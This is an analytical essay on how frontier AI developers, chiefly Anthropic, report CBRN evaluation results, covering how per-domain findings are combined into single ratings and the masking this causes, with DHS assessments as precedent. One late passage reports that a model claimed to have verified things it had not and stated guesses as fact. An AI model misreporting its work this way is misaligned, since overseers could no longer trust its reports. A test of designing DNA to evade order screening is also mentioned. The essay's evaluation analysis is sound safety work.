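# Single CBRN risk ratings and results by weapon domain in frontier AI disclosures

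## CBRN ratings and the documents that carry them

Before a company releases one of its most capable AI models (a "frontier" model), it usually tests how much the model could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It then publishes the results in a long technical document. Most readers remember a single finding from it, either a risk level or whether the model crosses some threshold. That finding often covers two or more of the four weapon types, or domains, together.

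*Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), by the Geneva Association and IFTRIP, traces the term CBRN to the cold war, when the letters were ABC (atomic, biological, chemical) and later NBC. The grouping suits the two insurance bodies and emergency services because they prepare for rare events with very large losses. Someone testing an AI model has the narrower question of what a would-be attacker still lacks and whether a model could supply it, and the answer differs a great deal across the four domains.

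### The four domains

Chemical weapons poison people directly. The main classes are nerve, blister, blood and choking agents. Much of the chemistry has been in the open literature for decades, so the main obstacles for an attacker are obtaining controlled ingredients and learning to produce and deliver an agent in quantity. Because a poison does not multiply, harm is limited by the amount released and the number of people within reach of it.

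Biological weapons use living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, or toxins. Toxins fall between the chemical and biological categories because they are chemicals that organisms make, but the Geneva Association and IFTRIP classify them as biological. A contagious agent can spread well beyond the people it first infects, so the amount released does not determine the harm. Most of the relevant knowledge is public because medicine depends on it.

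In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute the common view that the main barrier for a biological attacker is tacit knowledge, the hands-on laboratory skill that can't be learned from text. If that view is right, a chatbot would help an attacker little. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments that rely on it are flawed and may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, along with past efforts to document how to produce viruses. The first example is from chemistry, so it bears on virology only by analogy.

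Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The main obstacle is getting the material. The size and type of the source limit the harm, much of which would be contamination and evacuation. A language model would probably be of comparatively little help with these weapons.

A single nuclear weapon could destroy a city, but building one requires fissile material, which in practice only state programmes produce. The general physics is in textbooks, but governments classify the details of weapon design, so a private company can hardly write or mark a realistic test without a government's help. Testing in the other domains mostly doesn't have this problem.

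Developers' priorities differ from the historical record of attacks. Drawing on a University of Maryland database, the Geneva Association and IFTRIP count 273 attacks between 1990 and 2023 in which non-state groups or individuals deployed an agent. Their table lists 240 chemical attacks, 23 biological, 4 radiological, none nuclear and 6 with several agents (the figures in their running text differ by a few). Chemical agents account for 6,036 of the 6,140 casualties that the agents themselves caused. Yet when Anthropic activated stricter "CBRN" protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, its tests initially had a major focus on biological weapons, which it explained by their potential consequences. It is reasonable to rank the domains either by past attacks or by the worst case, and the term CBRN is compatible with both rankings.

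### Framework, card, risk report, filing

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic describes the original principle as an if-then commitment: if a model exceeded a certain level of capability, called the capability threshold, the company should introduce stricter safeguards. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the thresholds but weakens the commitment to act when a model exceeds them. For each threshold, it lists in separate columns what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

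Developers publish a system card with a model to describe the tests on that model, the safeguards and the decision to release it. Some companies call this document a model card or model report.

Anthropic's Risk Reports are instead due every three to six months, and each covers all models publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Besides addressing capabilities, Anthropic must present its evidence, explain how well its safeguards work, and assess the risk that remains under each threat model (a description of who might do harm with the model, and how). It must also give an overall risk assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The public version can contain redactions, which Anthropic commits to disclosing.

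Regulatory filings are documents that a developer owes under a particular law, and there the legislator's definitions apply. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act. The two tracks have begun to merge in the company's own cards. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, of July 24, the chemical and biological thresholds belong to the scaling policy alone. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, of September 1, they belong to the policy and the compliance framework both. (Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards; Mythos, the less restricted version, is open only to vetted users.)

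Results appear in these documents in a set order. Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and bases its final determination on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots. The system card, published at release, gives the outcome and says whether the new model changes the assessment in the latest Risk Report. The next Risk Report then covers the new model along with all the others, while filings follow the timetable set by law. Risk Reports can therefore lag behind new releases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the position on July 15, so readers who want to know about Mythos 5.1 must rely on the September system card until the next report appears.

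### What counts as evidence

Developers rely mainly on automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift trials. These methods differ in cost and in how directly they address the main question of whether a model changes what a person can do.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. On a multiple-choice virology benchmark with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two longer tasks about acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.81 and 0.87. Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as "notable", a label that neither rules in nor rules out a dangerous capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such tests, under which developers would explain which threat model a benchmark belongs to and which results, if any, would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability.

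In expert red-teaming, specialists work through a harmful scenario with the model and judge what it gave them. Anthropic's reviewers scored uplift from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. With so few reviewers, one person's skill at using the model can change the overall result.

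Uplift trials are the most direct test of how much a model helps people. McCaslin and colleagues cite a definition under which these trials measure how access to a model affects people's performance, relative to existing tools such as internet search, often with random assignment. A tabletop exercise that Anthropic reports for Mythos 5.1 does not meet this definition, because every team had the model. Five PhD-level biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. This is good evidence that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists, at least on this task. Seven of nine participants also thought the task would be impossible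 without the model, but the exercise did not test that.

Anthropic may leave out uplift trials and similar work, largely because of their cost, when a model does not advance the frontier. Claude Opus 5 went through only automated tests.

### Finding, determination and rating

Readers of these documents easily confuse findings, determinations and ratings. A finding is a test result, such as the 0.58 above. A determination is the developer's decision on whether the model crosses a threshold. A rating is the level the developer announces.

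The card for Mythos 5.1 contains benchmark results, a threshold judgment and a risk rating, and the threshold judgment is worded more firmly toward the front of the document. After the benchmark results on known biological weapons, Anthropic writes that the model's capabilities "may cross" the lower of its two thresholds. In the summary of conclusions, it calls the question difficult to answer with full confidence and adds that it has conservatively treated earlier, less capable models as having crossed the threshold. In the executive summary, it judges that the model has the capability. Anthropic rates catastrophic risk in this category as "low, but still not negligible" with the model's safeguards in place, so a model can cross a threshold and still have a low risk rating.

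The findings do not settle the determination either. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as the earlier Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic nevertheless judged Opus 5 the weaker model for novel weapons, which a reader with only the benchmark scores would not have guessed. The judgement rested partly on a benign trial in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design campaign by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs in its one run, while an early snapshot of Opus 5 failed to deliver in either of its two. Three runs are thin evidence, but Anthropic describes broader weaknesses of the same kind, and its judgement may well be right.

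A determination sometimes reflects doubt more than a positive finding. Anthropic called its 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons.

A rating can change even when no test result does. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported in August that the company had disclosed this filtering gap in its Risk Report and downgraded its own February verdict. The downgrade resulted from a safeguard failure and did not require the discovery of a new model capability.

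### Two axes: domain and threat model

A report can divide CBRN results in two ways, by weapon domain or by threat model. A threat model covers who the attacker is, what skill and money they have, and whether the weapon is known or novel. Anthropic's two thresholds, labeled CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, divide results only by threat model.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. Under the current policy, a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

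CB-2, which Anthropic reworded in May 2026, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the primary barrier to developing them. Anthropic spells this out as a comparison. With the model, a well-resourced team could go all the way from designing an agent to deploying it, where otherwise it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Footnotes fill in the terms:

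- A well-resourced team has, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programmes.
- The small number of specialists is in the hundreds, say.
- "Otherwise" means, for instance, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.
- The weapons could cause events with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

The pandemic yardstick in that last footnote is an odd fit for a threshold that covers both chemical and biological weapons. A contagious agent could meet it much more readily than a chemical one, for the reasons of scale described above, so in practice CB-2 probably applies more to biological weapons than to chemical ones, though Anthropic does not say so.

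Set out on both axes, the evidence for Mythos 5.1 looks like this:

| Domain | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Red-teaming | Red-teaming |
| Biological | Red-teaming, tabletop exercise, virology benchmarks, a test of evading DNA-order screening | Red-teaming, tabletop exercise, benchmarks on RNA design and on viral shells |
| Radiological | No threshold in the policy | No threshold in the policy |
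| Nuclear | No threshold in the policy | No threshold in the policy |

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for CBRN development by moderately resourced state programmes, according to its list of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026). The weapons thresholds in its 2026 policy name only chemical and biological weapons.

A card can therefore give much detail on one axis and very little on the other. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic sorts its automated tests into known and novel weapons, but all of them are biological. The company states that it did no dedicated chemical red-teaming for the model, and instead describes monitoring and filters for chemical content. Its determinations still cover "chemical and biological" weapons. The Risk Reports also use the known/novel axis. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic gives a chapter to "CB weapons threat model 2", with one overall risk assessment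 for both domains. The practice dates back to at least 2025, when Anthropic published an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 whose table of contents lists only biological results under "CBRN evaluations".

CB-1 is worded "chemical and/or biological", so a model can cross the threshold through strength in either domain. The announcement is the same either way, which makes it harder for outside readers to tell which domain was responsible.

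## How results in four domains become one rating

A developer may test a model in all four domains and rate each one Low, Medium or High. To announce a single CBRN rating, it then needs a rule for combining the four levels. A safety framework may not state that rule, but the wording of its thresholds often implies one.

### Four ways to combine the levels

The most cautious option is to use the highest domain level as the overall rating. A model that is High in biology and Low in the other three domains is then rated High overall.

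A threshold worded "chemical and/or biological" has much the same effect. It is either crossed or not, and a model that is strong enough in one domain crosses it just as a model that is strong enough in both does.

If the overall rating is an average, a low rating in one domain can offset a high rating in another. If Low counts as 1 point, Medium as 2 and High as 3, a model with one High and three Lows averages 1.5, halfway between Low and Medium. Averaging also assumes that the steps from Low to Medium and from Medium to High are equal, which a verbal scale doesn't establish.

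Experts can also judge all the evidence together. They might base the rating on the domain with the highest risk, or give less weight to a domain where the tests were weak, so two panels could reach different ratings from the same results.

The table applies each rule to two hypothetical models.

| Rule | Model A: biology High, the rest Low | Model B: chemistry and biology Medium, the rest Low |
|---|---|---|
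| Highest level | High | Medium |
| Threshold met by either domain, set at High | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Average with equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expert judgement | Depends on the panel | Depends on the panel |

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold uses "and/or", so it follows the either-domain rule. CB-2 puts chemical and biological weapons under one test and is most naturally read the same way, so a model that could replace the scarce experts in biology alone would cross it. The company's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 also fits this rule. Anthropic tested mainly for biological risks but protected against CBRN weapons as a group, which makes sense only if one domain is enough.

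Anthropic's risk ratings, by contrast, consider safeguards as well as capabilities and read like overall judgements. None of these wordings suggests an average across domains.

Readers can apply the same test to other frameworks. An "or" between domains implies that one domain is enough, as does a threshold for help with "CBRN weapons" that doesn't separate the domains. A plain "and" is ambiguous because "chemical and biological weapons" may just be the name of the category.

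### Counting the profiles

The highest-level rule is easy to examine with numbers. If C, B, R and N stand for the levels in the four domains, then:

rating = max(C, B, R, N)

Each of the four domains has three possible levels, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible profiles. The rating is Low only if all four domains are Low, which is one profile. It is Medium if no domain is High and at least one is Medium, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 profiles. The other 65 profiles have at least one High domain and are rated High.

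Describing real disclosures requires a fourth possible entry for each domain, "not assessed". If the developer leaves untested domains out of the calculation, there are 4⁴ = 256 profiles, and the same reasoning gives the counts in the right-hand column.

| Rating | Every domain tested | Some domains possibly untested |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 15 |
| Medium | 15 | 65 |
| High | 65 | 175 |
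| Total | 81 | 256 |

The highest rating therefore gives the least information about the domain results behind it. Even when every domain has been tested, a High rating is consistent with 65 of the 81 profiles. Exactly one domain is High in 32 of those 65, and all four are High in only one. Biology is High in 27, fewer than half.

These counts are not probabilities. A model that is good at biology is probably good at chemistry too, and nobody would expect a language model to reach High in the nuclear domain first. An informed reader who sees "High" will guess biology and usually be right. But that guess comes from outside knowledge, and it fails in the cases that would surprise people, such as when a model reaches High in chemistry first.

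A Low rating, by contrast, is very informative when every domain was tested, because it means all four are Low. But if the rating leaves out untested domains, Low fits 15 profiles. Only one of these has results for all four domains, and four have a result for only a single domain.

Untested domains matter less when the rating is High, because testing them can't lower the maximum. Testing them could raise a Low or Medium rating, so that rating is only a minimum while some domains remain untested. A developer might fill a gap with a conclusion drawn from another domain's tests, but readers couldn't tell this from the rating alone.

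The problem remains with only two domains and two outcomes, as in Anthropic's current thresholds. If each domain can be above the threshold, below it or untested, there are nine profiles. Five give "crossed", one gives no result and three give "not crossed". Two of the three "not crossed" profiles include an untested domain.

### How masking works

Consider two successive models from one developer.

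| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear | Highest level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | Low | High | Low | Low | High | 1.5 |
| Later model | High | High | Low | Low | High | 2.0 |

Chemistry has gone from the bottom of the scale to the top, and the rating has not moved. This is masking.

The rating is the highest of the four domain levels, so a change in one domain affects it only if that domain's old or new level is higher than every other domain's. If biology had been at Medium, chemistry's rise to High would have raised the rating. But biology is at High, the top level, so no change in the other three domains can change the rating. It is High for all 27 combinations of their levels, from all Low to all High.

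The single rating may also not show a fall in one domain. If biology dropped from High to Low while chemistry rose to High, the rating would still be High, although the developer would now be dealing with a high risk in chemistry instead of biology.

The average rises from 1.5 to 2.0, so it reflects the change in the table. But it puts the earlier model, which is High in biology, between Low and Medium. For a safety decision, that is probably the worse error, because it could leave a dangerous capability without the protections it requires.

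As models improve, a single rating becomes more likely to hide changes in weaker domains, because the strongest domain reaches the top of the scale and stays there. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having crossed CB-1, so it would announce the same result for a successor with new chemical abilities.

How much this matters depends on what the rating is for. If it only triggers one set of protections for every domain, those protections were already on and the change in chemistry requires nothing new. If the protections differ by domain, the change may require new filters, different monitoring or other experts. A reader of the whole system card may also find the change in the red-teaming results, if the developer tested chemistry and reported it separately.

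### Lessons from risk matrices and composite indicators

Research on risk matrices, tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority level, deals with a similar problem. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can also give identical ratings to risks of very different sizes, which Cox calls range compression.

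Range compression also occurs in CBRN ratings, although they combine four hazards and a matrix combines two properties of one hazard. The 81 profiles form 3,240 pairs, and the highest-level rule gives both profiles the same rating in 2,185 of them, or about two-thirds.

Matrices can also rank hazards in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from Cox's work, involving environmental damage from fuel leaks under a US military standard. The highest-level rule can produce a similar inversion. If each domain has an underlying danger score and High starts at 10, a model that scores 10 in biology and 1 in each of the other three domains (13 in total) is rated High, while a model that scores 9 in all four (36 in total) is rated below High.

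Someone who cares only about the single worst capability would accept that ranking, but someone who thinks four nearly dangerous domains give attackers more options would reject it and want the scores added together.

Cox advises using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements embedded in them. The risk consultant Talbot agrees, but criticises Cox's paper for defining consequence levels poorly and leaving out proper likelihood descriptions. If he is right, better definitions would remove some of the problems, but not masking, which comes from taking the maximum, however well each level is defined.

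The other body of research concerns composite indicators, which are single scores built from many measures, usually to compare countries. The standard guide is the 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, produced by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its running example is a United Nations index of technological achievement. On a scale of 0 to 100, Finland and Japan have similar overall scores (74 and 70) but very different scores for patents (19 and 100) and internet use (86 and 21).

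The handbook's term for this kind of offsetting, which averages allow, is compensability. The European Commission recommends considering methods that rule it out when several goals are equally legitimate and a gain in one should not make up for a loss in another. The highest-level rule does this bluntly, since three safe domains can never lower the rating set by a dangerous one. On this point, the research supports the wording that developers such as Anthropic have chosen.

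A geometric average, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, normally allows less offsetting than an ordinary average because it penalises low scores. This is useful in most indices, where a low score is bad. On a danger scale, where a high score is bad, it instead lowers the rating of a model with one dangerous domain. A model with one 3 and three 1s gets about 1.3 instead of 1.5. The method would help only if the developer reversed the scale to measure safety.

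An average also needs weights, which the European Commission describes as essentially value judgements. Equal weights are also a choice. If a developer averaged individual tests, the domain with the most tests would count the most, which for Mythos 5.1 is biology. Giving more weight to better data would also distort the average, because domains that are hard to measure would count for less, regardless of their danger. The nuclear domain is one example, because realistic nuclear tests are hard to write.

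One method from the handbook can make expert judgement more explicit by giving each expert a fixed number of points to divide among the measures according to their importance. It works best with no more than 10 to 12 measures, so four domains would be easy to handle. The European Commission also recommends recalculating the result under other rules to see how much it depends on the choice of rule. That check would show a large difference for the model with one High and three Lows, which is High under one rule and closer to Low than to High under another.

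A single composite score is easier to interpret than a long list of measures, can be followed over time, and attracts public attention, which can help hold those responsible to account. The European Commission adds that a composite can reduce the visible number of measures without dropping the underlying information. It also warns that a composite may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction isn't transparent, and may lead to bad policy if it ignores what is hard to measure. The OECD similarly says that users often misinterpret indexes it publishes because they can't see how the numbers were produced.

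Most of these benefits depend on publishing the component scores with the total. Finland's total of 74 does little harm when its patent score of 19 is published beside it. Following a score over time is less useful for CBRN ratings, because the maximum across domains stops changing once one domain has reached the highest level.

### The Homeland Security precedent

In 2007, a presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to produce an integrated risk assessment for all CBRN weapons, a more ambitious task than a three-step rating. Bennett (2008), who managed the programme, described the plan in *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in DHS Science & Technology*. The first report was due by June 1, 2008, with updates at least every two years.

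A combined assessment was attractive because it allowed direct comparison between weapons. DHS had already delivered a bioterrorism assessment in 2006, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that it didn't indicate how worrying bioterrorism was relative to other threats. An assessment of one domain can't show that. DHS also wanted to compare medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, across the different weapons.

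DHS based the integrated assessment on separate ones. Its analysts estimated how likely an attack with a given agent was and what harm it would cause, using software that ran through millions of hypothetical attacks. Bennett's slides describe a similar approach in each domain. For chemistry, analysts cut an initial list of more than 10,000 chemicals to 60. One assessment covered both radiological and nuclear weapons.

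The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *National Preparedness* (2011) that DHS based the 2008 integrated assessment on that year's biological and chemical assessments plus an appendix on radiological and nuclear weapons. For the 2011 edition, DHS planned to use the first full radiological and nuclear assessment. After that, it intended to publish the integrated assessment every four years, one year after the other three. Each of the four assessments had its own working group of experts from several agencies.

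DHS's combined assessment differs from an AI developer's rating in two ways. DHS combined numerical estimates of risk, so a change in any one of them could in principle change the total. The separate assessments also remained available, so officials with access could look up the domain behind a result, though the public could not because the assessments were classified.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, along with models far more detailed than the data could support. The council, an arm of the US National Academies, advised against basing decisions on the model until DHS had corrected it, and against using it in that form for chemical or radioactive threats. DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the report with a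 technical review. If the council was right, sharing one approach across domains could have introduced the same faults into every domain's results and then into the total.

Two years later, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined the department's risk work as a whole. It distinguished integrated analysis, which puts all risks on one common metric, from comparative analysis, which sets them side by side without a common metric. It concluded that combining widely different risks on one metric was impractical and likely to be "inaccurate or misleading", and it recommended comparative analysis.

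The committee's verdict covered everything DHS deals with, including hurricanes and floods, so it doesn't apply directly to the four CBRN domains, which have more in common. The committee also recommended that DHS keep and report the estimates for each dimension of risk when an analysis combines several, and this applies more easily to CBRN. It was more hopeful about integration for choosing between protective measures, since one measure may reduce several risks.

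The same review describes a composite that one component dominates. The federal emergency agency, FEMA, was supposed to hand out security grants according to threat, vulnerability and consequences. It set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant, which removed it from the formula, and for most programmes weighted threat at 20% and consequences at 80%. Population made up most of the consequences component. The National Research Council observed that the result was roughly a population count and asked FEMA to say so explicitly. A developer whose CBRN rating in practice follows biology should likewise say so.

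The Department of Health and Human Services, which prepares the United States for the medical side of a bioterror attack, was one of the most important intended users of the integrated CBRN assessment. According to the National Research Council, the department declined to rely on the 2008 integrated assessment, the biological assessments of 2006 and 2008, or a chemical assessment. This shows that combining assessments can't make up for low confidence in the parts. It is poor evidence against aggregation itself, because the department rejected the separate assessments too.

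Use within DHS was patchy too. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) reports that more than 20 assessments, including studies of single agents, had cost at least $70 million since 2004. GAO checked 12 response plans and found that the assessments had directly informed two. Officials said the assessments had indirectly informed seven more, but GAO could not verify this. Planners had not used them for the other three, and for two of those, officials told GAO they didn't know the assessments existed.

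GAO also looked at seven DHS capabilities for detecting or responding to attacks. Its summary gives two examples of how DHS used the assessments, each involving a single domain. DHS used the biological assessments to confirm that its BioWatch programme could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk, and the chemical assessments to check its chemical detectors. Someone choosing a chemical detector needs to know about chemicals and has little use for a combined figure.

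The law on medical countermeasures is even more specific. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 requires DHS to decide which agents threaten the population enough to affect national security. By 2011, GAO had counted 14 such decisions, of which 12 concerned biological agents, one radiological agents and one nuclear agents. None concerned a chemical agent, although chemical agents caused almost all the casualties in the University of Maryland attack records that the Geneva Association and IFTRIP cite. A single CBRN figure based on either source would mostly reflect one domain.

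GAO recommended written guidance on when and how DHS staff should use the assessments, and the department agreed. In April 2016, officials told GAO that they had put the guidance on hold indefinitely while they worked on new tools. They had identified 102 DHS programmes with some influence on CBRN terrorism risk and were trying to estimate how much each could reduce it. A common scale is useful for that purpose because a budget office may have to choose between a biological programme and a nuclear one. The work was still at an early stage, and GAO closed its recommendation as not implemented.

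## Telling which domain a rating rests on

Attribution means tracing a rating to the evidence in each domain it covers. For each domain, the reader checks whether the developer tested this model in that domain, drew a conclusion from other evidence, or offered no conclusion. Readers of a system card usually have only that document and must work backwards from the rating. By contrast, after the Department of Homeland Security combined its CBRN assessments, officials could still consult the separate chemical or biological assessment to see where a result came from.

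A direct finding about a domain comes from testing the model in that domain. When chemists work through a weapons scenario with a model and score the help it gives, the result is a direct chemical finding, even if few chemists took part.

An inferred finding rests on evidence from another model, another domain, or both. A developer can argue that a stronger predecessor posed limited chemical risk and that the new model therefore does too. It can also argue that a model with unremarkable biology scores is unlikely to be exceptional at chemistry.

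Some domains have no published finding. The developer may state that it ran no tests, or it may not mention the domain. A statement is much more useful, because if a developer never mentions radiological weapons, readers can't tell whether it found little risk, kept its results private or ran no tests.

An inferred finding can be better evidence than a direct one, because a handful of reviewers can miss what a model is able to do, while a comparison with a far stronger model can be nearly conclusive. The two kinds go wrong in different ways, so readers should check who did the testing behind a direct finding and how hard they pushed the model, and whether the evidence behind an inferred finding applies to the domain.

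### From "CBRN" to "CB"

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic put its weapons tests in a section on CBRN evaluations, and its threat models focused on biological risks. Eight of the section's ten kinds of test are biological, including virology tasks, questions about biological weapons and a biology research benchmark. The other two are rounds of expert red-teaming whose names don't identify a domain. None of the test names refer to chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

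Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the heading between the 2025 addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, which used "CBRN", and the February 2026 Risk Report, which used "CB". The thresholds had also narrowed. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, 2026, Anthropic prints the old and new wording of CB-2 side by side, and both name only chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic does not discuss radiological or nuclear weapons in the chemical and biological sections of that card or the July card for Claude Opus 5. It does not say there why it left them out or how much it thinks a model could help with them.

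Anthropic's threshold for automated research comes closest to covering the two missing domains. It concerns AI systems that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic lists weapons development among its example fields. As written, the threshold could cover nuclear weapon design. But it is very high, and Anthropic's evidence is about AI research, such as whether the model could replace the company's own research staff.

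The shorter heading is more accurate in one respect, because it no longer implies results in domains for which the 2025 list had no named test. But a reader comparing a 2025 card with a 2026 card could take the missing letters as good news about nuclear risk, which neither the May nor the July card supports.

The table shows what kind of finding each card has for each domain.

| Card | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear |
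|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (2025) | No test identified as chemical | Direct | No test identified as radiological or nuclear |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Inferred from an earlier model, biology tests and an organic chemistry test | Direct, automated tests only | Outside both thresholds |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | No separate conclusion; included in an overall comparison with another model | Direct, automated tests and a small protein-design trial | Outside both thresholds |
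| Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Direct, expert red-teaming | Direct, automated and human-run tests | Outside both thresholds |

Every row has direct findings on biology, probably largely because of cost. Anthropic can rerun its automated tests on each new model, and every automated weapons test in the three 2026 cards is biological. For direct evidence on chemistry, the company needs chemists, and it brings them in only for some releases.

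The gap may not close soon. Anthropic wrote in May that it had prioritized new tests for novel weapons over better tests for known ones, because new models at the public frontier get the CB-1 protections by default. Both tests for novel weapons in that card concern biological sequences.

### How Anthropic inferred the chemical risk of Opus 4.8

Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk on Opus 4.8 because the model was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Anthropic states that it did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming of Opus 4.8. It considers the chemical risk "bounded by these prior findings", which refers to what chemists had reported about Mythos Preview.

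Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The chemists judged Mythos Preview about right. They found it good at synthesising information from the literature, which would save an attacker time, but prone to occasional errors and sloppy reasoning that would lead to failure.
2. Opus 4.8 is not more capable overall than Mythos Preview on the automated biological tests.
3. Opus 4.8 is not more capable than Mythos Preview on a test of organic chemistry.
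4. A model that is no better on those tests is no better at helping someone with chemical weapons.

It follows that the chemical risk from Opus 4.8 is no higher than the risk the chemists found in Mythos Preview. The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, but Anthropic states only the first three.

The biological results support the comparison fairly well. On Anthropic's nine general life-science evaluations, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and did slightly to moderately worse on the other seven. It also scored higher on two of the weapons-related tests, but Anthropic gives reasons to discount both results.

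In one test, models had to design DNA fragments that get past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes the gap mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and it doesn't use this test for threshold decisions.

The other test involved predicting how well RNA sequences work. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set slightly better than Mythos Preview, with a correlation of 0.786 against 0.768. Anthropic then added an analysis of the top 5% of sequences, where Opus 4.8 fell to -0.029 and Mythos Preview scored 0.214. The new measure makes sense because a designer would make only the most promising candidates, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had chosen it before seeing the result.

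The organic chemistry scores are closer. On a test of skills such as predicting molecular structures and reaction products, Opus 4.8 scored 86.2% and Mythos Preview scored 86.5%. Anthropic fairly calls the two models "on par". But using one model as an upper bound on the other requires evidence that the second is no more capable than the first, and a tie shows only that they are about equally capable. From the tie alone, either model could be better at a related task that nobody has measured. The biology scores suggest that Mythos Preview is more capable, but only if biology is a good guide to chemistry.

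The test may also have become too easy to show differences between strong models. By July, Anthropic had added harder problems recommended by expert chemists, and Opus 4.8 scored 50.4% on the new version.

### What would make the inference fail

The unstated premise is the weakest part of Anthropic's argument. Even if the correlation across models between scores on these tests and the ability to help with chemical weapons were as high as 0.9, models with identical scores would still differ in that ability. Their spread would be about 44% as large as the spread across all models (√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44). At a correlation of 0.8, it would be 60% as large. Anthropic's argument doesn't include an estimate of the correlation.

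Anthropic's own scores show that biology and chemistry results can move separately. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, the organic chemistry score rose from 77.2% to 86.2%, while the score on a virology test with images fell slightly. Someone who followed only the virology test would have missed the nine-point gain in chemistry. Anthropic deserves credit for including a chemistry test, but that test measures general skills. The company says it is concerned about the long series of difficult steps required to acquire and weaponise a chemical agent, and a score for predicting reaction products is weak evidence about most of those steps.

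Sloppiness is even harder to infer from test scores. According to the chemists, Mythos Preview had useful knowledge, but its mistakes made it less useful. A new model with the same knowledge and fewer mistakes could be more dangerous without scoring any higher.

The evidence on whether Opus 4.8 is more careful is mixed, and none of it comes from chemistry. Anthropic reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flawed code unreported. The company also describes cases from internal use in which Opus 4.8 claimed to have verified something it hadn't, or stated as fact a guess it could easily have checked.

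Refusals are another possible weak point. A model that declines part of a dangerous task gets a low score, which is unsafe in an argument about an upper limit because it can understate what the model can do. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic says that its tests use the final model with safeguards unless otherwise specified, and it specifies no other version for the biological tests. For Opus 5, it also tested a version without harmlessness safeguards and reported the highest score from any version. In September, Anthropic wrote that the automated tests for known weapons were prone to low scores caused by refusals. Some of Opus 4.8's lower scores may therefore reflect refusals more than inability, but the card doesn't show how many.

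Risk depends on who can use a model as well as on what it can do, so even a sound limit on capability isn't a limit on risk. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as its most capable general-access model and ranks Mythos Preview above it, so Mythos Preview can't have been open to the general public. If two models are equally capable, the one that many more people can use poses more risk unless its safeguards offset the wider access.

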